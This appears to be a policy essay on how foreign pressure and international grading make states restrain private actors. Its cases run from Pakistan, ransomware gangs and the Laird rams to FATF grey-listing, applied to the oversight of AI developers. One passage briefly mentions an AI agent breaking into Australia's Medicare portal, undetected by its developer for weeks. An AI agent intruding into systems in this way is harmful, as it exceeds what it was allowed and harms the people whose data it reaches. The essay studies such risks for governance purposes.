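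Pakistan did much less against the Afghan Taliban's leaders and their allies in the Haqqani network, who attacked American troops in Afghanistan from Pakistani territory. Many Pakistani officers saw these groups as a source of influence in Afghanistan and as protection against an India-friendly government there. In September 2011 Admiral Mike Mullen, the top American military officer, told the Senate that the Haqqani network acted as a "veritable arm" of Pakistan's intelligence agency. Pakistan rejected the charge and said that its army was overstretched. The army was indeed overstretched, but that does not explain why Pakistan so often left alone the groups that were useful to it.

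The United States could not easily threaten Pakistan more, because most supplies for its forces in Afghanistan travelled through Pakistan for most of the decade. After an American airstrike killed 24 Pakistani soldiers in November 2011, Pakistan closed the route for seven months. Where the United States cared most, it acted directly. It carried out drone strikes and, in May 2011, killed Osama bin Laden in a raid in Abbottabad without warning Pakistan.

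The evidence also fits Pearlman and Atzili's account of a divided regime. If a government bans a group while its intelligence service helps that group, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the government is lying or has lost control of the service. The same problem could arise if a home state banned a type of AI training while its defence ministry kept paying for it.

### Russia and the ransomware gangs

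Ransomware gangs break into computer networks, scramble the data and demand money to restore it. In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide hit Colonial Pipeline, which supplies nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for several days. Weeks later another gang, REvil, attacked the meat producer JBS, which paid $11 million. Both gangs were thought to operate largely from Russia, and their software avoided computers in Russia and neighbouring countries. Washington complained that Russia tolerated the gangs, but it did not accuse the Kremlin of ordering the attacks.

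When they met in Geneva that June, President Joe Biden gave President Vladimir Putin a list of 16 types of critical infrastructure that should be off limits to attack. In July REvil struck up to 1,500 businesses through Kaseya, a supplier of IT management software. Biden told Putin by telephone that he expected Russia to act against such gangs even when the state had not sponsored them. He warned of consequences if it did not, which was coercion of a host state without an explicit military threat.

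Russia took no visible action for six months. Meanwhile, the United States and its partners hacked REvil's servers, had one suspect arrested in Poland and seized $6.1 million from another. On 14 January 2022, Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, announced that at the request of the United States it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected REvil members. The FSB seized cash, cryptocurrency and 20 luxury cars. An American official said that one of those arrested in the raids was behind the Colonial Pipeline attack.

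The raids showed that Russia had been able to act against at least some of the hackers, but American threats may not have been the reason it did. Russian troops were gathering near Ukraine at the time, and some observers thought Moscow was showing Washington the cooperation it could get in return for concessions. The White House said it saw no connection with Ukraine.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. The next day Conti, another leading gang, declared its support for the Russian government and threatened to retaliate against the country's enemies. In April a Russian official said the United States had closed the two countries' channel for discussing cybercrime. The REvil case was reduced to charges over stolen payment card data. Four defendants were sentenced to between four and a half and six years in prison in 2024. Four more received five-year sentences in 2025 but were released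 because of the time they had already spent in custody. According to the analysis firm Chainalysis, ransom payments worldwide fell in 2022 but passed $1 billion in 2023.

Russia had a cohesive government and a capable security service throughout, but it cooperated only briefly. Pearlman and Atzili's condition may therefore be necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because a strong government can use its strength to resist pressure instead of passing it on.

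### How much can these cases prove?

English (2019), reviewing *Triadic Coercion*, calls the Israeli experience a "useful laboratory", but it includes only one coercing state and a handful of host states, and the episodes within each country are not independent of one another. Coercing states also choose when to threaten and when to strike. Suppose a state privately warns ten hosts, six comply at once, and it bombs the other four without success. A study of the bombings would find only failures, even though the threat worked in six of the ten cases. The record of open coercion may therefore make threats look less effective than they are.

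It is also unclear what should count as success. Just Security identifies only two long periods when the Israeli-Lebanese border was relatively quiet, and one of them ran from the 2006 war to October 2023. The war failed if Israel's aim was to make Lebanon disarm Hezbollah, but the result looks much better if the aim was fewer attacks. Even then, Just Security credits deterrence directly between Israel and Hezbollah. The United States largely got what it wanted from Pakistan over al-Qaeda but not over the Haqqani network, so that decade can't be judged simply as a success or a failure.

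Finally, most of the hosts, like the proxies that Berman and Lake studied, were weaker than the states that pressed them. States have occasionally pressed a stronger one. *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* (2023) cites the Soviet Union's success in making the United States coerce Israel during the 1973 war. But the Soviet Union was a nuclear superpower, and Israel depended on American weapons. A middle-sized country pressing the United States over AI could not expect the same response.

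### What changes when the group is an AI company?

An AI developer is far easier to control by force than a militia. It has registered offices, named directors, bank accounts and large data centres. Officials can deliver an order to stop a project, and directors who ignore it risk fines or prison. The government would not have to fear that enforcing the order would split its army. Developers also make their addresses public to attract customers and staff, whereas the REvil suspects, though unarmed, had reason to hide.

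Expertise matters more with AI, however. While a soldier searching a warehouse can recognise a rocket, an inspector walking through a data centre cannot see whether the chips are training a permitted model or a forbidden one.

The harder question is whether the government would want to act. A frontier developer is a lawful business that may serve the government's foreign policy by keeping the country ahead of its rivals. It also has a kind of public support, from customers, employees and people whose pensions are invested in it. It does not threaten the regime with violence, so the government lacks the motive that Pakistan had in Swat. On all three of Fraiman's measures, restraining such a developer could harm the government's interests. A government that came to fear its own developers' systems would have its own motive to act, and might do so without any foreign threat.

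The Pakistani case suggests that a home state might comply selectively. It could prosecute a start-up whose agent had broken into a foreign hospital, while protecting a large developer whose hacking model its armed forces wanted to use. A threatening state that judged compliance by counting prosecutions would be misled, and would learn more by checking how the home state treated the developer it valued most.

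Compliance would also have to last. Russia could satisfy an American request with one day of raids, but preventing accidental crossings requires monitoring every month. A home state could start inspections while relations were good and quietly withdraw the inspectors after an unrelated quarrel.

For a government facing a frontier developer, strength would still mean cohesion and capacity. The government would be cohesive if one authority could stop a project and the defence ministry, the intelligence agencies and the ministry for industry could not exempt that project. It would have capacity if it could find out what the developer was doing, had the legal power to change it, and employed people who knew which changes would help. It would also need enough authority to keep an order in force when the developer's share price fell, its staff protested and its lawyers went to court.

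A country can have a huge economy and a powerful army and still be weak in this sense. If it lacks only the capacity, a threatening state could achieve more by sharing testing methods and training inspectors than by imposing sanctions. If it lacks the will, that help would make little difference, and its leaders would have a strong incentive to claim that they lack the capacity.

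## What have states done when threatened over their own companies?

Shipyards and machine-tool makers resemble AI developers more closely than militias do. They are lawful businesses with known addresses, and their governments usually want them to prosper. Britain faced foreign pressure in the 1860s because private yards were building warships for the Confederacy. In the 1980s, Japan faced pressure over companies that had supplied the Soviet navy, and West Germany over companies that had supplied a Libyan poison gas plant. China faced worldwide condemnation in 2018 over a researcher who had edited the genes of human embryos. The British case is the most revealing, because the government acted under a threat of war even though its legal powers were doubtful.

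### The escape of the *Alabama*

The Confederacy, the slaveholding states that broke away from the United States in 1861, had no navy and little means of building one. It sent an agent, James Bulloch, to order ships from private yards in Britain, which had declared itself neutral. The Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819 forbade equipping or arming a ship in Britain for a foreign country's war. Bulloch's lawyers advised him that a yard could still build the ship, as long as nobody armed it there.

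*The Laird Rams*, by the historian E. D. Adams, explains that British officials read the Act as requiring proof of an offence before they could seize a ship, and by the time they had proof the ship was usually gone. The United States had faced the same problem in 1838, during a rebellion in Canada, and passed a temporary law that let officials seize ships on suspicion.

The American consul in Liverpool, Thomas Dudley, had been watching a suspicious ship at the Laird yard since November 1861, according to the case that the U.S. State Department later put to arbitrators. In June 1862 the American minister in London, Charles Francis Adams, asked the foreign secretary, Lord Russell, to stop it. Russell referred each complaint to other departments. On 26 July he received an opinion from a leading barrister that the evidence was conclusive, and two days later he asked the government's own lawyers,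 one of whom was ill, for an immediate answer. On 31 July, after the ship had sailed, the government sent out the order to stop it.

The ship took on guns near the Azores, became the *Alabama* and spent two years capturing American merchant ships. Many American owners feared it so much that they moved their vessels to British and other foreign flags.

Historians still disagree about why the *Alabama* got away. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Alabama Affair* lists the main explanations as an unclear law, Bulloch's cunning and an informant in the Foreign Office. In 1865 someone showed the American minister a purported copy of a Foreign Office clerk's warning to a Confederate agent. If the copy was genuine, one junior official may have helped defeat his own government's order.

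### A threat that nobody spelled out

By then the Laird yard had agreed to build two far more dangerous ships, known as the Laird rams. Each was more than 220 feet long, with 4½ inches of iron armour and an iron beak below the waterline that could sink the wooden warships blockading the Confederacy's ports.

In March 1863 Congress passed a bill that let the president license privateers, which are privately owned warships. The secretary of state, William Seward, said they would hunt raiders like the *Alabama*. British officials did not believe him, because a privateer would probably lose a fight with the *Alabama* and the Confederacy had no merchant ships worth capturing. They concluded that the privateers would stop British ships suspected of trading with the Confederacy, and that this would lead to war. Seward did little to correct them. He told the British minister in Washington, Lord Lyons,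 that New York merchants thought even war with England was better than their present losses.

E. D. Adams argues that the privateering plan was the real threat and that it worked. In February, Russell had written that the cabinet saw no way to improve the neutrality law. On 5 April, officials seized the *Alexandra*, a smaller ship meant to join the *Alabama*. Before the end of the month, Seward assured Lyons that the privateering plan was on hold for now.

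The argument is more convincing for the *Alexandra* than for the rams. E. D. Adams quotes a letter in which Russell told the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, that he had ordered the detention of the rams, and dates it 3 April 1863. But Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, records Russell reading the same sentence to the House of Lords on 15 February 1864 as part of a letter of 3 September. The later date fits the events better, since work on the rams continued all summer. The privateering threat probably led Britain to test its law in April, but it did not settle what would happen to the rams.

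In June 1863, a court ruled in the test case that the government's seizure of the *Alexandra* was unjustified. The government lost its final appeal in April 1864.

### September 1863

Bulloch had meanwhile transferred the rams on paper to Bravay, a French firm supposedly buying them for Egypt, with a secret condition that let him buy them back. Dudley's informants watched the yard every day, and the American minister sent Russell evidence or protests four times in July and August. The threatening state was therefore doing much of the home state's monitoring.

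On 1 September Russell replied that there was no legal evidence against Bravay and that the government could not interfere with the rams. Two days later he directed that they should not leave. Orders went to the customs officers in Liverpool on 5 September. The same day the American minister, who had not heard of the decision, warned Russell in a note that letting the rams escape would mean war. The minister learned on 8 September that they would stay.

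Russell later told the Lords that this note could not have influenced his decision because he had made it before the note arrived. The dates support him, but earlier threats could still have influenced him. The minister had warned in July that Britain would become a participant in the war if the rams got out. In April, Lyons had advised that Britain should keep the ships from sailing without letting Americans think "they had gained their point by threats". A government with that aim would deny yielding to threats whether or not it had done so.

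The American side was careful too. According to the *Diary of Charles Francis Adams, 1863*, the minister meant his note only to gain time. He had left out the part of his instructions describing what Washington planned to do, because he thought revealing it would remove any chance of a peaceful way out. Because the threat was vague, Britain could comply without public humiliation.

Britain also had its own reasons. Liverpool shipowners had petitioned for a stricter law in June because they feared that a future enemy of Britain would build raiders in neutral ports.

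Russell acted without the proof he had said he needed. He wrote that the attorney general supported the detention as a matter of policy but "not of strict law", and he accepted that the government might have to pay damages. A British naval attaché inspected Bravay's papers in Paris and was satisfied that the firm really owned the ships. Hansard for 29 April 1864 records a long speech attacking the government for holding the ships indefinitely when the builders had promised a week's notice before handing them over. The speaker quoted another critic, Sir Hugh Cairns, who had summed up the government's defence as "We have violated the law for the purpose of vindicating the law."

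Whether a threat against a state changes a company's conduct depends partly on the state's legal power over that company. Here that power was weak, and the government made up for it by taking the legal risk itself. It could do so partly because the target was two unfinished ships in a dock.

### Buying the rams

The government formally seized the rams in October 1863 and prepared for a trial, but never held one. In May 1864 it bought both ships for the Royal Navy. According to Hansard for 30 May 1864, it paid £195,000 for them as they stood and expected to spend another £25,000 on finishing them. The owners had first asked for £300,000.

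The attorney general told the House of Commons that a jury might have decided against the government, particularly because political feeling could affect the verdict. He added that the builders might have believed in good faith that they were within the law, and that owning the ships was the surest way to keep them out of the war. He denied that doubts about the meaning of the Act had played much part. This is hard to accept entirely, because the government had lost the *Alexandra* case the month before. English (2016), in a doctoral thesis also called *The Laird Rams*, says the government bought the ships to avoid a war with the United States.

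An MP asked whether the deal would encourage shipbuilders to speculate in warships. The attorney general thought it would not, because the owners said they could have sold the rams elsewhere for more. But the MP had a point, since British taxpayers bore the cost of the American threat and the Laird yard admitted no offence. Later in 1864 another ship, the *Sea King*, left London and became the Confederate cruiser *Shenandoah* near Madeira.

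A modern home state could likewise pay a developer to hand over a dangerous model or give up a project. This might work for a single, identifiable system, but it would be a poor way to change everyday practices, such as how a company supervises its internal agents. Other developers might also start risky projects in the hope of a similar offer.

### The law of 1870 and the award of 1872

The attorney general had hoped in 1864 that no new law would be needed, but Parliament passed one on 9 August 1870, three weeks after the start of a war between France and Prussia that again threatened to draw in British shipyards. The *Foreign Enlistment Act 1870* made it an offence simply to build a ship with reasonable cause to believe that it would serve in a foreign war against a friendly state. Offenders faced a fine, up to two years in prison, or both, and forfeited the ship to the government. If such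 a ship did enter a foreign navy, the builder in many cases had to prove that he had not known it would.

The Act also solved Russell's problem with evidence by letting a minister order a ship's detention on "reasonable and probable cause", without proof of guilt. The owner could go straight to court, which could award damages if the government had lacked good cause. A builder whose contract predated the war could escape punishment by reporting it at once and giving security that the ship would not leave.

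These provisions would apply fairly directly to AI. A law could let the government pause a training run on reasonable suspicion, but require it to hold a quick hearing and to compensate the company if the suspicion proved unfounded. Companies might resist such a power less than an unlimited one, and officials would not have to choose between breaking the law and letting the project finish.

Under an 1871 treaty, Britain and the United States submitted the claims over the escaped ships to five arbitrators, who ruled in Geneva on 14 September 1872. Trans-Lex's *Alabama Claims Arbitration 1872* reproduces the decision. All five found that Britain had failed in its duties over the *Alabama*. The tribunal held that the orders to detain the ship had come too late to be carried out, and that weak laws did not excuse Britain. By majorities, the arbitrators also held Britain responsible for the *Florida*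 and for what the *Shenandoah* did after leaving Melbourne, and awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold.

Britain spent £220,000 on the rams, about $1.07 million at the gold exchange rate, or roughly a fourteenth of the award. Prevention was much cheaper, but ministers in 1862 could not have known that they would ever have to pay.

### Toshiba Machine and the Soviet submarines

During the Cold War, the United States, Japan and their allies agreed through a committee called CoCom to restrict sales of military technology to the Soviet bloc. Each government enforced the rules on its own companies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, broke the rules by selling the Soviet Union eight advanced milling machines. A Norwegian company, Kongsberg, supplied the electronic controllers. American officials said the machines allowed the Soviet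 navy to make quieter propellers, which made its submarines harder to detect.

The companies had obtained the Japanese government's approval for the exports by misdescribing what they were selling, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*. The machines could move along nine axes at once, but TIMEWELL's *Export control violation case studies* (2026) reports that the paperwork described them as two-axis machines. A study by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, describes Japanese export control at the time as based largely on trust, with officials expecting companies to fill in applications truthfully.

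There are two accounts of how the sale was discovered. In one, an employee of a trading firm involved in the sale tried to blackmail his colleagues and then informed CoCom. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change back to the sale. The affair became public in the spring of 1987, about three years after the last machines were delivered.

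Members of Congress responded with bills to punish both companies. A September 1987 document at the Reagan Library shows that the Reagan administration argued the deeper problem was weak national export controls, which allied governments had to fix. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year and doubled the number of investigators monitoring sensitive exports. It also changed its trade law in 1987, raising the maximum prison sentence from three years to five and the maximum export ban from one year to three.

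Prosecutors could not charge anyone with selling the machines because a three-year time limit had expired, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. They could prosecute only the later supply of parts and software. In March 1988 the Tokyo District Court fined the company about $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences.

According to a customs ruling reproduced by TariffLens, Congress still passed a trade act later in 1988 that banned imports of all Toshiba Machine products for three years, with exceptions that included contracts made before 30 June 1987. Japanese officials had protested that enforcement was their job and that American sanctions would set back their work, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*.

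Their complaint points to a weakness in the threat: a government has less reason to act against its companies if it expects the penalty regardless. Japan had tightened its law and prosecuted the company within a year of the affair becoming public, and the United States still imposed the penalty. But a $15,000 fine could hardly deter a large manufacturer. By banning imports, the United States could impose a heavier penalty on the company without relying on a Japanese court.

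The sales had ended before the pressure began, so the Soviet Union kept its milling machines and the pressure could only prevent new sales. It apparently had some effect. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported a year later that enforcement was much stricter and companies were nervous. Japan also disciplined a firm over sales to China and charged another over sales to North Korea.

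### The Libyan plant at Rabta

West Germany's government knew far more than Japan's, and it took longer to act. Imhausen-Chemie, a chemical company in Lahr, played a central part in building a factory at Rabta in Libya. American and German officials said the factory was for making chemical weapons, while Libya said it was for medicines. Imhausen sent goods through a trading company in Hong Kong, and other German suppliers later said they had believed they were equipping a pharmaceutical plant, according to NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities*.

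West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, reported as early as 22 April 1980 that Libya was developing a chemical weapons plant with the help of German experts. The U.S. Senate's *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (1989), which draws on the German government's own chronology, lists 24 BND reports on Libyan chemical weapons activity by the beginning of 1989 and repeated American requests for action from 1984. German leaders later admitted that they had known since 1986 that a German firm was supervising the construction, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Poison Gas Laws*.

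On 1 January 1989 the New York Times put the story on its front page. JTA's *Germans to Investigate Firms' Connections to Libyan Plant* reported that Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised his government would discuss the matter, and that Foreign Minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher said Bonn would oppose American attempts to make Germany responsible. An official investigation at first appeared to clear Imhausen.

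The government soon had to explain why it had not acted. In *Bonn Confirms Libya Poison Gas Plant*, the Los Angeles Times quoted the finance minister as saying the early reports were too vague to justify legal measures. He added that the BND had strongly urged the government not to investigate Imhausen publicly, because this would expose the BND's sources. The law was also hard to apply, since much chemical equipment has civilian uses and often passes through brokers.

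These may have been excuses, but similar problems could arise with AI. A spy agency might learn that a developer was training a forbidden system and be unable to tell the regulator, or the regulator might know and have no evidence it could use in court. A threat against the state can change the developer's conduct only if the official with the power to stop the work has information he can act on.

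Police arrested Imhausen's former head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, on 10 May 1989, four months after the story broke and about three years after the government knew that a German firm was involved. In 1990, a court sentenced him to five years in prison. Three of his staff were sentenced to 10 to 16 months in October 1991 (Los Angeles Times, *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*). The affair also sped up reform of the export laws (Nowack and Zagaris, 1989, *Update on German Export Control Legislation*).

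None of this undid what Imhausen had supplied. American intelligence reported in March 1990 that the plant was running again after a pause of about a year. The arrest of the company's head did not end the wider trade either. Shortly after it, a prosecutor in Munich indirectly confirmed that more than 100 West German technicians were helping to develop missiles in Libya, according to JTA's *West German Court Won't Free Man Said to Have Aided Libya*.

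### China and the gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos to make the children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. Most scientists thought nobody should do this yet, because its safety was unknown and the children could pass the changes on to their descendants. People around the world condemned the experiment, but no government is known to have threatened China with punishment.

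There is no public evidence that China's national leaders knew of the experiment beforehand. A court later found that He Jiankui had forged ethics committee approvals, but it heard the case in private, so outsiders cannot check what university or ministry officials knew.

China had only ethics guidelines from 2003 to govern such work, and apparently no statute on editing embryos, according to the Library of Congress (2018). The authorities began investigating immediately and published draft rules within about three months. On 30 December 2019, 13 months after the announcement, the court convicted He and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reported that He received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It also revealed that a third edited baby had been born.

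A group of Chinese bioethicists welcomed the verdict but argued that the conduct the court described had broken only ethical norms and administrative rules. In a statement published by the Center for Genetics and Society, they suggested that the court may have been trying to fill a gap in the law. Like Russell, then, the Chinese authorities stretched an existing law to cover conduct its drafters had not had in mind.

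Two years after the He Jiankui scandal, China amended its criminal law to make implanting edited human embryos a crime, with sentences of up to seven years. It adopted the amendment on 26 December 2020, and the law took effect on 1 March 2021. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, notes that the new offence still comes under illegal medical practice. It is therefore unclear how the law would have applied if He Jiankui and his team had been medical providers.

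The case suggests that a government may not need to be threatened if it has its own reasons to act. China lost little by restraining one researcher, and the experiment had embarrassed China when it wanted recognition for its science. It would have had more to lose by stopping a large company whose work it considered vital.

### What the cases have in common

| | British shipbuilders | Toshiba Machine | Imhausen-Chemie | He Jiankui |
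|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conduct** | Warships for the Confederacy, 1862–63 | Milling machines for the Soviet Union, early 1980s | Chemical weapons plant in Libya, 1980s | Gene-edited babies, announced in 2018 |
| **What the government knew** | Repeated American warnings | Approved the sales on false information | Knew of the plant from 1980 and a German firm's role from 1986 | No public evidence that national leaders knew |
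| **Foreign pressure** | Threats of privateering and war | Threat of trade sanctions, later carried out | Diplomacy, then publicity | Condemnation only |
| **Legal powers** | Needed proof before a seizure | Export licences, with a three-year limit on prosecution | Export licences, with gaps for civilian goods | Guidelines and a general law on medical practice |
| **Response** | Stopped the rams 8 weeks after the first evidence; bought them in 1864 | One-year export ban; trial within a year of exposure | Arrest 4 months after exposure | Immediate investigation; conviction after 13 months |
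| **Heaviest penalty at home** | None for the Laird yard | $15,000 fine and suspended sentences | Five years in prison | Three years in prison and a $430,000 fine |
| **New law** | 1870 | 1987 | Reforms from 1989 | Adopted 2020 |
| **Did the conduct stop?** | The rams never reached the Confederacy, but a later cruiser did | It had ended before exposure | Imhausen's part did, after it had helped build the plant | Yes, after three births |

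The Laird rams are the only case here in which the government acted before any harm was done. Britain had already seen the *Alabama* escape, and American agents were supplying evidence about ships that anyone near the dock could see. In the other cases, the government took firm action only after the affair had become public, by which time the goods had arrived or the children had been born.

States also passed new laws after the harm was done. Even Britain, which stopped the rams by stretching an existing Act, did not repair that Act until a different war threatened. Existing legal powers usually failed because of a specific requirement, such as proof in advance or a time limit on prosecution, and nobody had treated the gap as urgent until a company used it.

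The size of the threat does not explain how severely governments punished the people responsible. Britain paid the owners even though it faced possible war, while China imprisoned the researcher without facing any threat. Britain wanted to keep two ships in port and could do that without punishing anyone. A threatening state that mainly wants to prevent a crossing might accept that no one is punished, although this would do little to discourage the next company.

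### How far can the cases be trusted?

These affairs are well known because somebody exposed them. Without the New York Times story, the BND's reports might have stayed secret for decades, and Rabta would look like a case in which nothing happened. Other governments have presumably ignored private warnings about their companies without the press finding out. If so, the known cases make pressure look more effective than it is.

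Cases where pressure worked quietly are missing too, as they are from the record of threats over armed groups. Nobody knows whether the unrecorded failures outnumber the unrecorded successes, so the known cases cannot show how often pressure works. They are better evidence of how a government behaves once it can no longer ignore the problem.

Some of the evidence also comes from interested parties. Russell was defending his reputation when he told the Lords that threats had not influenced him, and the official account of He's closed trial comes from a state news agency. In most of the cases, publicity and foreign pressure came at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether ministers feared a penalty or just wanted the embarrassment to end. The case of the rams is the best evidence that a threat mattered, but even in that case Britain's shipowners wanted a stricter law for their own reasons.

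### Could a government act in time with AI?

Britain moved quickly once Russell changed his mind in September 1863. The orders to the customs officers came four days after his letter saying he could not interfere. But the rams had been under construction for more than a year, and the builders expected to need at least another month.

Some AI crossings might leave officials as much time to act as the rams did. If a forbidden training run occupied a large data centre for months, they could stop it halfway, provided they knew about it and had the power to do so. But they would still lack Dudley's advantage, because nobody can tell from outside a data centre what its chips are training.

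An intrusion by an AI agent would usually be over before any government could respond. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal took about an hour, and four days is nearly a hundred times as long. OpenAI itself had no record of the intrusion for up to 54 days. Once the home state heard of such an event, it could investigate, punish and try to prevent another, as Japan did after 1987, but only precautions already in force could have prevented the first.

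Publishing a dangerous model's weights would be more like the sailing of the *Alabama*. Preparations might take weeks and leave signs, but an order to stop it would be useless if it arrived a day late. The *Alabama* escaped while Russell was waiting for a legal opinion. To do better, a home state would have to decide in advance who could order a halt and on what evidence.

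## Does grading countries on how they police private firms work, and could it work for AI?

In most of the cases so far, the home state acted firmly only after its company had done the damage. Other governments could instead assess in advance how well a state supervises its companies, and restrict its access to their markets if the supervision is poor. Governments already do this for banking, fishing and aviation, and a country can fail the assessment even if nobody has caught one of its companies breaking a rule.

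Graders, like a regulator that can inspect precautions, can act before a crossing, so smaller penalties can work. In the earlier invented example, if graders had an 80 per cent chance of noticing that a state lacked oversight, any restriction that cost it more than $6.25 billion a year would be enough, compared with a $333 billion penalty after a crossing. But a government could satisfy the graders with new laws while its companies carry on as before.

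### The financial grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. These standards require governments to make banks check their customers and report suspicious payments.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes how the grading works. A team of about five experts collects documents from the government and then usually spends ten working days in the country. At least 27 weeks later, the FATF's members discuss the team's report and settle its wording. They grade the country both on whether it has the required laws and on whether those laws work in practice.

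The FATF publishes two lists three times a year. The grey list covers countries with serious weaknesses that have agreed to fix them, and the black list covers those that have made too little progress. In October 2026 the black list consisted of Iran, North Korea and Burma, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea.

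Foreign banks penalize countries on the grey list, although the list itself imposes no formal restrictions. Their software often flags payments involving listed countries for staff to check manually. Some banks stop dealing with banks in a listed country because the extra checks cost too much. Banks there then lobby their own government for new laws, according to UCLA's summary of *The Bankers' Blacklist*, a book by the political scientist Julia Morse. This gives foreign governments a domestic ally with money at stake. AI developers that lost foreign customers because of their government's poor oversight might similarly lobby for better oversight.

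### How much does a listing cost?

The effect of a listing is hard to isolate because a country with weak financial rules may lose investment for other reasons. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) used lasso, a statistical method that selects the most relevant control variables from a large set. It found that, in 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country joined the gray list.

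Lagarda and Verastegui found a smaller effect in 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP in the months around a listing, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for a country that produces $100 billion a year. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the date of publication, which slower economic trends could not easily explain. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss when they left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships.

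Other results are weaker. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that international banks moved resources away from listed states. Kida and Paetzold put that estimate at a fall of around 15 to 16 per cent in bank inflows, but the sample contained only ten listed countries. When all 47 countries listed in the period are included, the fall shrinks to 2 to 3 per cent and could be due to chance. Banks may have little need for the list because they can buy risk profiles of individual customers from specialist companies.

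Payment records suggest a smaller effect. Kida and Paetzold report that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer cross-border payments, while the number they sent did not change consistently.

The 2026 estimates are probably the best available, because they separate the effect of the listing from the effect of what banks had already learned during the evaluation. But they cover only formal channels, and some of the money may have moved to cryptocurrency or informal transfers. Listing probably costs emerging economies something, but how much is uncertain. Ministers may also fear a listing more than it would hurt them, and the threat can work as long as they believe it.

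### Laws passed and conduct changed

The effect on legislation is clearer. Morse found that the listings significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. An FATF review of evaluations since 2013 found "huge progress" in passing laws and regulations. CoinGeek, citing the review, reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily adopted the FATF's recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012.

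The equivalent figure for effectiveness was only 21 per cent. Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says* reports a similar gap for rules requiring companies to reveal their real owners, with 52 per cent of countries having the necessary laws but 9 per cent meeting the standard in practice. The closest parallel to overseeing AI developers is the supervision of banks and other businesses, which was effective in 10 per cent of countries, according to NGM's *FATF AML report*.

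These failures also occur in wealthy countries. Nershi (2024) notes that 96 per cent of states have largely or fully met the FATF's demand to make money laundering a crime. Yet in field experiments, banks often failed to screen customers as the law required, and wealthy countries were among the worst. Transparency International's *Glass quarter full?* adds that governments too often act because of a scandal or an upcoming FATF visit.

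It is even harder to tell whether the system reduces crime. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities intercept between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of illicit funds. There is little evidence that the system succeeds, though the estimates don't prove that it fails, because they leave out criminals whom the rules deter.

### Thailand's yellow card

The European Union grades countries on how they control their fishing boats. Since 2010 it has required imported fish to come with a certificate from the boat's flag state that the catch was legal. If the European Commission thinks a state is not controlling its fleet, it can issue a yellow card, a formal warning that begins a period of talks. If the state then does too little, it gets a red card, and the EU bans imports of fish caught by its boats.

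The Commission gave Thailand, one of the world's largest seafood exporters, a yellow card in April 2015. The military government issued a new fisheries law that year. It required satellite trackers on larger boats, set up centres to inspect boats as they left and entered port, and raised the penalties for illegal fishing. The Commission withdrew the card in January 2019 without having banned Thai fish.

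Some of these measures affected the boats directly. A captain whose position officials can track has a reason to stay out of closed waters that an unenforced law would not give him. Other checks achieved less. In 2018 Human Rights Watch reported that forced labour was still widespread on Thai boats, and that the government had described inspecting more than 470,000 fishery workers without finding a single case. The EU's card concerned illegal fishing, not working conditions, but the inspections show how a government can report impressive inspection figures without finding the problem.

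Thailand also faced pressure besides the card. In 2014 the United States moved the country to the lowest rank in its annual report on human trafficking, and in 2015 journalists exposed the use of enslaved fishermen. The reforms may have depended on military rule too, because the government could override boat owners who objected. In December 2024, more than a year after a civilian government took office, the lower house of parliament voted to loosen parts of the law.

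A grader therefore has to keep checking after a country passes. The Commission has issued second yellow cards to Panama and Ghana, years after withdrawing their first ones.

### Audits of aviation regulators

Aviation has two layers of grading. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits each state's system for supervising airlines and airports. ICAO publishes the results and can flag a "significant safety concern", but it cannot stop anyone from flying.

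National regulators impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, assesses whether other countries' regulators, rather than their individual airlines, meet ICAO's standards. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines cannot start new services to the United States, although they can usually keep existing ones under closer checks.

In January 2014 the FAA downgraded India, mainly because its regulator had too few trained inspectors. India hired more and regained the top rating in April 2015. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexico needed more than two years and changes to its aviation law to regain the top rating. In the meantime, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States, while their American competitors could still add routes between the two countries. India and Mexico are both large, so grading can work on large countries as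 well as small ones. In both cases the restrictions fell on airlines, which could tell ministers exactly how much they cost.

Some countries need help more than pressure. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and ICAO later declared its safety concern resolved. But the EU kept Kyrgyz airlines out of its airspace for years afterwards, so graders can disagree about the same country.

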